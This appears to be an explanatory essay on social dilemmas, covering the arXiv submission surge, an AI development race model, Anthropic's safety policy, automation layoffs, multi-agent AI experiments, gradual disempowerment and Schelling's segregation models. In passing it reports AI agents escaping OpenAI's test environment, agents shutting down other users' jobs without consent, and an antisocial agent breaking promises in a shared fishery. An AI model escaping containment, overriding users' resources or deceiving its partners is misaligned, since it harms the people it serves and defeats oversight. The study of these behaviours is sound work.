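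Submissions to arXiv roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. 闻乐 (2026) reports in the Chinese outlet QbitAI that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while the other categories roughly doubled. arXiv complained of thin papers on narrow subjects and of "salami papers", in which authors slice one study into several.

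In Boudon's scheme, the earlier conditions are cheap AI tools and the rewards that universities and funders give for publishing. Authors find that a second or third paper now takes little effort and that their colleagues are writing more, so many of them submit more. Together they send moderators more papers than the moderators can handle, although nobody intends to overwhelm them.

Not all of the increase is harmful. AI speeds up some parts of real research, and arXiv allows authors to use it as a tool. The composition effect is the strain on moderators' time and readers' attention, which have not doubled. Prachee Avasthi (2026) complains that the cap limits how much science enters the record each month to what moderators can handle. On this view, researchers who use AI to answer good questions quickly are held back by other people's thin papers. The cap does restrict them most, because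 it counts papers regardless of quality, and a rejected submission uses up part of the month's allowance.

Each extra paper gives its authors a publication but takes up moderators' time in the evenings. Authors also read other people's papers, and some of them moderate, so many people both benefit and lose out. Most of them get the papers they wanted and a server that is harder to use. This is much closer to Cristiano's universal discontent than the job market is. The exceptions are people whose careers advance on thin papers they would not otherwise have written.

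The parties also knew more than the job applicants did. arXiv had limited each submitter to three active submissions since 2024. In autumn 2025, 404 Media reported, it restricted review articles and opinion pieces in computer science because of a surge of AI-generated ones. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) quoted doubts that anyone could enforce the ban at scale. By October, arXiv had plainly anticipated the growth, and any author who followed the news could have too. But that author would have had little reason to hold back a paper, because it made up only one part in 40,000 of the load.

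The first results of the cap are not encouraging. Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, 4 per cent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is not much to go on, and the figure might have been higher without the cap. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noticed that large collaborations can get round the cap by taking turns to submit, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper.

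Even if nobody evaded the cap, it would restrain only people who would otherwise submit three or more papers in a month. If most of the increase comes from authors who used to post one paper a year and now post three, hardly any of them will reach the limit, and the cap will miss much of the growth. arXiv could check how much of the rise since 2024 came from submitters above the new limit. If the share is small, a stricter cap would mostly restrict careful people who have a busy month.

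Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and procedures. Better tools would let the volunteers handle more papers but would not change authors' reasons for submitting them. Universities and funders could change those reasons by judging researchers on a few chosen works, but arXiv has no say in how they hire or award grants.

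## Harms that everyone foresees and no one can stop alone

An author who knows that arXiv's moderators are overworked still gains by submitting one more paper. This is a social dilemma, in which each person benefits from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if everyone makes it. Merton's sources of unanticipated consequences cannot explain the result, because everyone involved may have foreseen it.

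Suppose two companies, A and B, are developing the same dangerous technology, and each can either slow down to make it safe or race ahead. The table ranks the outcomes for each company from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's score first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A scores 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down, because it loses its customers and still faces the danger that B creates. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both race and score 2, when both could have scored 3 by slowing down.

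Even if the companies studied the table together, agreed that racing is foolish and promised to stop, each would still gain by breaking the promise. They need something that changes the scores, such as a penalty for racing.

Knowledge would be much more useful if the scores were slightly different. Suppose each company would rather slow down with a careful rival than beat it, so that racing against a slow rival is worth 2 instead of 4. Each company then does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because a company that is sure its rival will slow down prefers to slow down too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard name for the harsher game in the table, the prisoner's dilemma, but it is not obvious which of the two games describes AI developers better.

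### A model of the AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to develop the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random level of ability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of ability minus *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

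Every team scores 0 if there is a disaster, and the winner scores 1 if its AI works. The other teams then score 1 − *e*, where *e* is their enmity towards the winner. If *e* is 0, they don't mind who wins, and if it is 1, they regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Ability matters more when *µ* is large. When *µ* is small, a team that takes few precautions can easily beat a more able one.

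Armstrong and colleagues looked for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. Suppose two teams with maximum enmity and a *µ* of 2 know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, and both take full precautions. Each wins half the time. If one cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005. But it also runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway. This lowers its chance of a safe win by 0.005, which cancels the gain, so both teams keep taking full precautions. With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so the extra risk lowers that chance by only 0.002. All five then reduce their safety levels to 0.4.

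The model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of ability (*µ*) | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Greater enmity between teams always raises the danger, and so does making ability less important. Adding teams usually raises it too, except when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the winner of a large race is then more likely to be an able team that did not need shortcuts.

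Every team in the model understands the odds of a disaster and none wants one. Surprisingly, information increases the danger. A team that knows nothing about anyone's abilities has to choose one level of caution for every case, whereas a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. When all abilities are public, the leader takes just enough risk to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake it, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

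The model's percentages are not estimates of any real risk, because its teams choose only once and can't merge, stop or learn from a small accident. Its result about information concerns knowledge of who is ahead, which AI companies give one another whenever they publish test scores. Outside inspectors would mostly reveal how careful each company is, and the model doesn't show that revealing this would do harm.

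### Do AI developers fit the argument?

The case for treating AI development as a social dilemma has three premises. Developers say that the risk is real, each believes that stopping alone would not reduce it, and each therefore continues. If all three are true, the danger is not explained by ignorance or by the imperious immediacy of interest (a focus on immediate results that excludes later ones), because the developers describe the danger themselves and have considered what happens beyond the next release.

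Many developers evidently think the risk is real. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI may advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months, AI agents as misaligned as those that had escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July, but more capable, could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

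The belief that stopping alone would not help is best documented at Anthropic. Its 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models became more dangerous. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went on without strong precautions, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to the news outlet Semafor, an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

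Anthropic makes a stronger claim than a social dilemma requires. In an ordinary dilemma, a company that slows down alone makes everyone else a little safer but puts itself at a disadvantage, so a company that cared only about the public would slow down. Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, in which case even a wholly unselfish company would continue. But Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, and no leading company has tested this forecast by pausing.

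Other developers' statements support the belief less directly. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow development without regulators' involvement. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, and not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A company could hold that view about who should decide and still think that its own pause would reduce the danger. *Pacing the Frontier* refers to intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Those that do slow down under such pressure lose ground to competitors, but their restraint may still be useful.

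Developers are continuing, though with more precautions. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whatever its rivals do. Limits on the pace of progress would depend on coordination among companies in democratic countries and, if possible, with authoritarian governments. Amodei also stressed that pacing does not mean halting model training. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that in December Amodei supported a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

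Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on what its rivals do. The two that involve delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace or dramatically speed up a leading team of human researchers.

| What Anthropic finds | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
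| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better precaution, at a comparable cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances but does not promise to.

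Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy was conditional too, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its precautions if competitors weren't taking similar ones. The company used to start from strong precautions and reserve the right to relax them, but it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. Such promises suit an assurance game, in which a company that wants to slow down only needs to be sure that the others will too, but they achieve little if every company waits for the others to go first.

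The premises therefore fit Anthropic well and other developers less certainly. Developers also have financial motives. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking share sales, although OpenAI had postponed its own while it worked on safety. But pursuing profit while aware of the danger is different from the neglect that Merton described.

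*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to evaluate risk from the ability to hold back when safety requires it. Carlsmith wrote it in a personal capacity while employed at Anthropic. Merton's list mostly concerns failures to evaluate risk, whereas a social dilemma makes it hard to hold back. The list would become relevant again if a pause by one developer alone turned out to be useful. Developers who had thought otherwise would then have been in error, perhaps because the belief suited them.

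### Would one company's restraint make a difference?

AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that critics of a lone pause attack a weak version of the idea. A company could stop its research on more capable models, move the staff to alignment and product work, and start again if nobody followed. This would limit the damage if the pause were a mistake, and test the forecast that rivals would race ahead. Irving doubts that a conditional agreement, in which each company pauses if the others do, would be easier to reach, because companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about one another's intentions. That is a problem for Anthropic's conditional promises, which require clear or strong evidence about competitors.

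Anthropic's history suggests that one company can influence others. After it published its policy in 2023, 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund write that these served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But a company sacrifices far less by writing a policy than by giving up a lead. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

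In the race model, the effect of holding back depends on which company does it. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome, so a team far behind achieves nothing directly by being careful, while a team with a large lead can take every precaution and still win. The case for pausing alone is therefore strongest for a clear leader, which is also the position in which Anthropic has promised to delay. If a leader's pause would greatly reduce the danger, the harm is not structural under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's looser wording, and most of the responsibility falls on that leader.

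A disaster caused by the race would be unintended, even though companies intend to win and some politicians want American AI to advance as fast as possible. Winning and the danger are separate results. Every team in the race model would prefer to win with complete safety, and it gives up some safety only because it expects to lose otherwise. On the lawyers' scale, such a disaster would be a case of recklessness.

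The table of two companies also makes the dilemma look harder than it may be. It describes a single choice, but a handful of companies watch one another's releases for years. A company that broke an agreement could expect the others to stop keeping it. Governments have sometimes overcome similar dilemmas. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. In September 2026, the leaders of the largest American AI companies signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026).

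But companies can easily abandon voluntary standards, and an agreement to slow down may be illegal. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) describes an antitrust suit, filed the same month, that accuses the four companies of harming paying subscribers by coordinating to slow development. The threat to stop cooperating is also a weaker deterrent if the first company to automate AI research could pull so far ahead that it no longer needed the others. Companies will therefore probably find it easiest to agree on precautions that require little sacrifice, and hardest to agree on a long pause when one of them is close to automating AI research.

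### Automation that costs firms their customers

Layoffs can also create a social dilemma. Workers are customers too, so a firm that replaces its staff with AI reduces demand for other firms' products as well as its own. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, modelled a market in which every firm foresees this and automates too much anyway.

The model has *N* identical firms that sell to the same customers. Replacing a worker with AI on one task saves a firm *s*, but the lost wages reduce total spending on the firms' products by *ℓ*. Because the firms share the market equally, the one that automates bears only *ℓ*/*N* of that loss. Automation also gets harder as a firm extends it to less suitable tasks, at a rate *k*. Unless the answer falls below 0 or above 1, the share of its tasks that each firm automates is

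(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*

and the share that would maximise the firms' combined profits is

(*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*

Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does, so *s* is $70. Laid-off workers replace 30 per cent of their lost wages and would have spent half of the rest on these firms' products, so *ℓ* is $35. There are seven firms and *k* is $100, so a firm that has automated half of its tasks must spend $50 to fit AI to the next one. Each firm bears only $5 of the $35 loss, so it automates 65 per cent of its tasks, although 35 per cent would be best for the firms as a group. Averaged over all tasks, the gain from AI is less than $2 when firms automate 65 per cent and about $6 when they automate 35 per cent.

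No firm can solve this by holding back, because automating 65 per cent is its best choice whatever the others do. A monopolist would stop at 35 per cent because it would bear the whole loss, so competition makes the problem worse. If AI suited every task equally well and each replacement destroyed more spending than it saved, then with enough firms in the market, all of them would replace all their workers and earn less than before. In the basic model, only a tax on automation fully corrects the incentive.

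The result depends on money leaving the market. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products, and the model leaves out spending by the firms' AI suppliers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also tried versions in which owners spend more or wages fall, and found that these changes usually shrink the problem without removing it. If laid-off workers find better-paid jobs, however, automation creates demand and firms automate too little.

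The case that everyone loses also depends on how the loss is measured. In the basic version of the model, firms sell as many goods as before at lower prices, so their losses are in money and customers can still buy the same total amount. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that when AI raises output, their measure understates what customers gain from lower prices. The case that everyone loses is therefore weaker than the fall in profits suggests.

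Employers have cited AI when cutting jobs. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. More than 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, and AI was reportedly a main reason in more than half of the cases. There are early signs that entry-level workers are the worst affected.

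These facts fit the model, but they also fit ordinary automation that benefits the firms, and a company may blame AI for job cuts it would have made anyway. Falling profits alongside mass layoffs would distinguish the trap from ordinary automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote in March 2026 that this pattern would require faster and larger displacement of workers than had happened so far, and they described the trap as a vulnerability in the economy rather than a current crisis.

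### AI agents that share a resource

People increasingly use AI agents that draw on the same resources as other people's agents. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent serving a whole group with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. Their 77 simulated scenarios covered researchers with a joint computing budget, programmers trying to get changes accepted before a deadline, patients at a fully booked clinic, and groups ordering food or booking trips. These are some of the results for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5:

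| Setting | One agent for everyone | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers' deadline: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, when facts arrived over several calls: patients booked successfully | 85% | 70% |

In the group orders and bookings, a single agent fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

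This resembles a social dilemma, but most of the failures seem to have had other causes. Many agents in large groups did nothing. For GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, the share of agents that ever acted on the computing budget fell from 82 per cent in groups of four to 25 per cent in groups of 16. In the group orders, the agent that completed the purchase had nearly always been sent the user's request, but had received it in time in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases.

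Better information and clearer instructions helped a great deal, which would not happen in a true dilemma. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders with Opus 5, it kept the user's request in 46 per cent of cases. When they also required it to read its messages before completing a purchase, the figure rose to 73 per cent. In the clinic, the separate agents' success rose from 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84 per cent, when they were told to give urgent patients same-day appointments and to act on everything they heard.

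GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, according to an AI judge that the researchers had not checked against human judgement. The affected users had reason to object, but runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it.

*Social Priors* (2026) studies a situation closer to a social dilemma, in which five AI agents share a simulated fishery. Five ordinary agents could sustain the fish for 12 months. When the researchers replaced one of them with an agent trained to be antisocial, no group lasted that long. In one run, the antisocial agent caught 30 tons in the first month while the others caught 10 each. Across the runs, it broke most of its promises about the next catch. The harm does not count as structural under DeepMind's counterfactual test because changing that one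 agent would have prevented it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Some researchers think that ordinary incentives could eventually cost people control of their societies. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that small steps in AI development could end in an existential catastrophe, without a sudden leap in ability or a hostile AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
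- As AI improves, competition gives firms and governments reasons to use it in place of people.
- Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to object.
- Losses in one area make others more likely. A government that raises most of its taxes from AI companies, for instance, has less to fear from a strike.

Each replacement can make sense to whoever carries it out, and foreseeing the final result does little to change their incentives. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents. It traces one route in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to afford basic needs.

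Critics question whether the process could continue for long enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. This assumption needs defending because AI companies depend on investors, customers, electricity and political permission. A society in which millions of people had lost their incomes might withdraw some of these long before it lost control.

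Slow change also gives people time to respond, but that helps only if they notice the problem while they still have enough power to act. Voters can get laws passed while governments still depend on them, but if the argument is right, the need for such laws becomes most obvious as that dependence fades. Nobody knows whether voters would see the need before they lost the power to act on it.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) examines a related scenario in which several AI harms make one another worse. Bales aims only to show that the scenario is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong. The case for gradual disempowerment supports a similar conclusion, because it describes a mechanism that could operate but not how strong that mechanism is compared with the forces against it.

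Researchers could test part of the argument without waiting for more advanced AI. States that live on oil revenue can tax their citizens less, and political scientists have long debated whether this makes them less responsive to those citizens. If it does, that would support the idea that states serve people better when they need them. The comparison is imperfect because an oil state still needs people as soldiers and officials, whereas capable AI might do those jobs too.

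## Sorting and tipping in Schelling's models

Thomas Schelling studied situations in which what a person does depends on how many others have already done it. One person's action can then prompt another's, and the population can end up with an outcome far from what anyone wanted. This differs from a race between AI companies, in which each company may gain from rushing whatever the others do.

### The segregation model by hand

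Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, set out a model that anyone can run with coins on a table. Its rules are simple:

1. Arrange the members of two groups at random, along a line or on a board with some empty squares.
2. Each person looks at a fixed number of nearest neighbours, and is content if at least a certain share of them belong to the same group.
3. A discontented person moves to the nearest place that meets this demand, without trying to predict what others will do.
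4. Each move changes the neighbourhood the person leaves and the one they enter, so check everyone again. Stop when all are content.

Suppose six Xs and six Os sit alternately in seats numbered 1 to 12 round a table. Each wants at least two of the four nearest people, two on either side, to be of its own kind. Anyone who is discontented squeezes in at the nearest acceptable spot, going right if two spots are equally near, and the others shuffle along. At first everyone has exactly two neighbours of their own kind, so nobody moves. Then the people in seats 6 and 7 swap places.

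| What happens | Seats 1 to 12 | Discontented |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sits alternately | X O X O X O X O X O X O | 0 |
| Seats 6 and 7 swap | X O X O X X O O X O X O | 4 |
| The O in seat 4 moves two places right | X O X X X O O O X O X O | 2 |
| The X in seat 9 moves two places right | X O X X X O O O O X X O | 3 |
| The O in seat 12 moves two places left | X O X X X O O O O O X X | 1 |
| The O in seat 2 moves three places right | X X X X O O O O O O X X | 0 |

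After one swap and four moves, all the Xs sit together and so do all the Os. On average, three-quarters of each person's neighbours are of the same kind, although nobody asked for more than half. The original seating would still satisfy everyone, but no single person can restore it.

Schelling's own example had 35 members of each of two groups in a random line, and each person wanted at least half of their eight nearest neighbours to be from their own group. At first, 26 people were dissatisfied. Two rounds of moves produced six solid blocks of between 6 and 16 people. On average, 81.5 per cent of a person's neighbours were then from their own group, and 30 of the 70 people had no neighbours from the other group.

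Schelling got much the same result on a board of 208 squares with 138 people, where the average share of like neighbours rose from about half to roughly four-fifths. The order in which people moved changed the details of the map but not its overall pattern. Making one group smaller separated it more. When he removed about half of one group from the line, its 18 remaining members ended up in a single block, because a scattered minority has few places where enough of its members already live close together.

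### What the pattern reveals about motives

An observer who saw only the final seating might conclude that the Xs and Os disliked each other, even though a survey would have found twelve people content with an even mixture. Schelling concluded that one usually can't infer individual motives from a collective pattern. Nor can one predict the pattern from the motives alone, because it also depends on the starting arrangement and the rules of movement.

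Two mistakes are easy to make with AI. One is to see that a group of AI agents has split into hostile camps and conclude that a developer made them hostile. The other is for a developer to check that each agent has only mild preferences and conclude that the group will behave mildly.

Schelling's model shows that mild preferences *could* produce segregation, but *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) warns against reading it as a claim that they do so in real cities. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook entry, calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation arose in America. Schelling himself left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and accepted that individual choice might matter less than either. Landlords who turn away Black tenants can produce the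 same map as the model, so the model can't show that nobody intended the segregation in a real city. An investigator would need evidence about how people came to live where they do, such as records of refused applications.

### When the result holds

Pancs and Vriend (2007), in *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited*, asked how much of the result depends on Schelling's assumptions about preferences. They gave every resident a strict preference for perfect integration, and segregation could still follow when each resident moved to the best place available. They therefore doubted that governments could bring about integration just by encouraging tolerance.

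Schelling had already noticed part of the reason. People who want a few neighbours from the other group but refuse to be outnumbered can move towards the edge of their own block, but they will not cross it. They compete for places near the boundary, and the blocks stay as they were.

Bruch and Mare (2006), in *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, raised a more serious doubt. Schelling's residents use a threshold to judge a neighbourhood either acceptable or unacceptable. In Bruch and Mare's simulations, high segregation appeared only with threshold preferences. When residents responded to each small difference in a neighbourhood's racial make-up, their preferences alone did not segregate them. Survey answers suggested that real people respond this way, so racial preferences might not be enough to explain the segregation of American cities.

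Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2009) replied in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change* that the contrast depended on how random people's moves were. If people follow their preferences closely, gradual preferences can also lead to segregation.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose two groups of equal size, Xs and Os, live in two neighbourhoods, A and B, and Xs make up 60 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B. In each round, everyone chooses again, and the odds that an X picks A are *e*^(*bd*) to 1. Here *d* is the difference between the two shares of Xs, initially 0.2, and *b* measures how closely people follow their preference. The Os choose in the same way. If *b* is 1, the share of Xs in A falls to 55 per cent, then to 52.5, and the neighbourhoods become evenly mixed. If *b* is 4, the share rises to 69 per cent, then 82, then 93, and settles at about 98, even though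 preferences are equally smooth in both cases.

Whether groups separate depends both on the shape of people's preferences and on how often people move for reasons unrelated to their neighbours, such as a new job or a cheap flat. AI agents could differ from people here, since a program that always picks the highest-scoring option leaves very little to chance. Such agents would then be more likely to separate than people with the same preferences.

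### Thresholds and critical mass

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) took the idea of a threshold from Schelling's work on segregation and applied it to any choice between two options whose drawbacks or benefits depend on how many others choose each. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. Someone thinking of joining a riot, for example, reaches their threshold when the crowd is big enough for the benefits to outweigh the risk of arrest.

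Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are then enough for the person with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all 100 have joined.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody follows. Newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them, even though the two crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

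The general rule is short. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of people who have acted by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) the share whose threshold is *x* or less. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

and the process stops when the two sides are equal. The result can be just as abrupt when thresholds follow the familiar bell curve. If 100 people have an average threshold of 25 with a standard deviation of 12, the equation gives about 4 rioters. If the standard deviation is 13, practically everyone riots. The average person is no keener on rioting in the second crowd, but a few more people are willing to start.

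These examples are awkward for the counterfactual test of structural harm. In the first crowd, if the person with threshold 1 had been slightly more cautious, 99 people would not have rioted. The riot is therefore not structural by that test, even though nobody in the square could have identified that person beforehand. It would be easier to apply a rule that slowed everyone's response than to find that person.

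Real crowds may be less sensitive to the exact mix of thresholds than Granovetter's. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour reduces this sensitivity and so makes cascades more predictable. In Granovetter's second crowd, for example, someone with a threshold of 2 might join after seeing only one rioter, which would restart the chain. Randomness can thus keep neighbourhoods mixed but also help a riot spread, so adding it to a system does not always prevent unwanted collective behaviour.

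Critical mass is the number of people who must act before the rest follow without further pushing. Suppose that 30 academics will each go to a seminar only if at least ten others go. An empty room and a full one are then both stable. If nine of them decide to attend regardless, the other 21 will still stay away, but if ten do, the remaining 20 will join them. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists seminars among Schelling's own examples, along with volleyball games, applause and bank runs, and describes the possibility of several stable outcomes as his main finding.

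Neighbourhoods can tip in the same way. Schelling supposed that people stay in a neighbourhood as long as their group makes up at least 25 per cent of it, and leave if its share falls below that. A neighbourhood where 30 per cent of people belong to one group can stay mixed indefinitely. If that share falls to 24 per cent, the whole minority leaves, and if they go where they are in the majority, they may tip that neighbourhood too. Reversing the change is much harder, because nobody wants to move first. A harm that works like this happens with little warning, and removing its original cause may not undo it.

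### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language models develop shared habits without being told to. They used a game from research on how people come to agree on names for things. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its last five games, and its instructions do not mention a larger population or reward general agreement.

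The agents still reached general agreement. With 24 agents and ten letters, populations of three of the four models settled on a single letter by the fifteenth round, while Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Agents also reached agreement in populations of 200 and with as many as 26 letters.

Some letters won far more often than others, although all were equally useful. This was partly because most agents started with A when they could choose from the whole alphabet, and the population settled on A. But when agents could choose only Q or M, populations favoured M even though agents with no memory of earlier games chose each letter about equally often in thousands of trials.

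Ashery and colleagues traced this bias to the way agents reacted to their first few games. One model, Llama 3.1, chose M 51 per cent of the time in the first game, 49 per cent in the second and 56 per cent in the third. The first two figures do not differ reliably from half. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M in 85 per cent of cases, while an agent with the opposite history went back to Q in only 45 per cent. As more agents chose M, it succeeded more often, which led still more agents to choose it.

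Calling the individual agents unbiased is therefore slightly misleading. They showed no bias when tested with an empty memory, but giving a single agent an invented history would have revealed it, which is how Ashery and colleagues found its source. Such testing is practical with two letters and two past games, because there are only eight likely histories to try. With more letters or longer memories, there are soon too many to test, and a real assistant's history is far more varied. Testing the whole group may then be the only feasible way to find the problem.

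The researchers also tried to overturn conventions by taking a population that already agreed on one letter and adding agents that always played the other. Everyone else switched once these committed agents reached a critical mass, which ranged from 2 per cent of the population with Llama 3 to 67 per cent with Llama 2. A favoured letter took more committed agents to dislodge than an unfavoured one. In Llama 3.1 populations, agreement on the unfavoured letter collapsed without any committed agents.

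Estimates for people also vary widely, from about 25 per cent in controlled experiments to as low as 0.3 per cent from some observers of real changes in language and customs. In a population of 48 AI agents, 2 per cent is a single agent, so the range means that a security team can't rely on a general rule such as "a few bad agents won't matter".

The experiment has clear limits. Every agent in a population ran on the same model, partners met at random, and only points were at stake. Agreeing on a letter is also much easier than agreeing on how to treat a customer, because an agent dealing with customers has instructions and may have reasons to refuse. The experiment shows that a group can acquire a preference that a simple test of its members would not detect, but it doesn't show how often this happens among agents at work.

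### Language models as Schelling's residents

Some researchers have put language models into the segregation model itself. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) makes the smallest change. In a standard computer version on a 20-by-20 grid, a language model decided which neighbours were similar to one of the residents, while all the others followed the usual rule. The overall behaviour did not change, which is unsurprising with one unusual resident among roughly 320. Some of the smaller language models failed at the simple task of sorting neighbours into similar and different.

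*Eco3S* (2026), a system for simulating societies with language models, reproduced Schelling's result more fully. A segregation index, which runs from 0 (an even mix) to 1 (complete separation), rose from 0.29 to 0.74, and average satisfaction rose from about 60 to 67. But these agents moved when the share of similar neighbours fell below a threshold. That rule produces segregation even among coins on a table, so the experiment is better evidence about the rule than about language models.

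Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, gave the models more freedom in a simulation of a block of 32 homes in mid-century America, where 30 per cent of households were Black at the start. Every half-year for ten years, each household learned about its neighbours and recent departures, then chose one action, such as chatting, looking at other homes or moving. One white and one Black household replaced each pair that left. The researchers then added a single sentence to every household's description and compared the results with those of an otherwise identical simulation. The table gives the percentage of each group that left per half-year, averaged over 12 versions that used four language models and various wordings.

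| What the added sentence expressed | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 5.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Dislike of living beside unlike families | 12.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Dislike of being outnumbered | 11.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Wish for mostly similar neighbours | 8.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Expectation that similar neighbours will soon leave | 10.4 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Wish for children to grow up among different people | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.7 |

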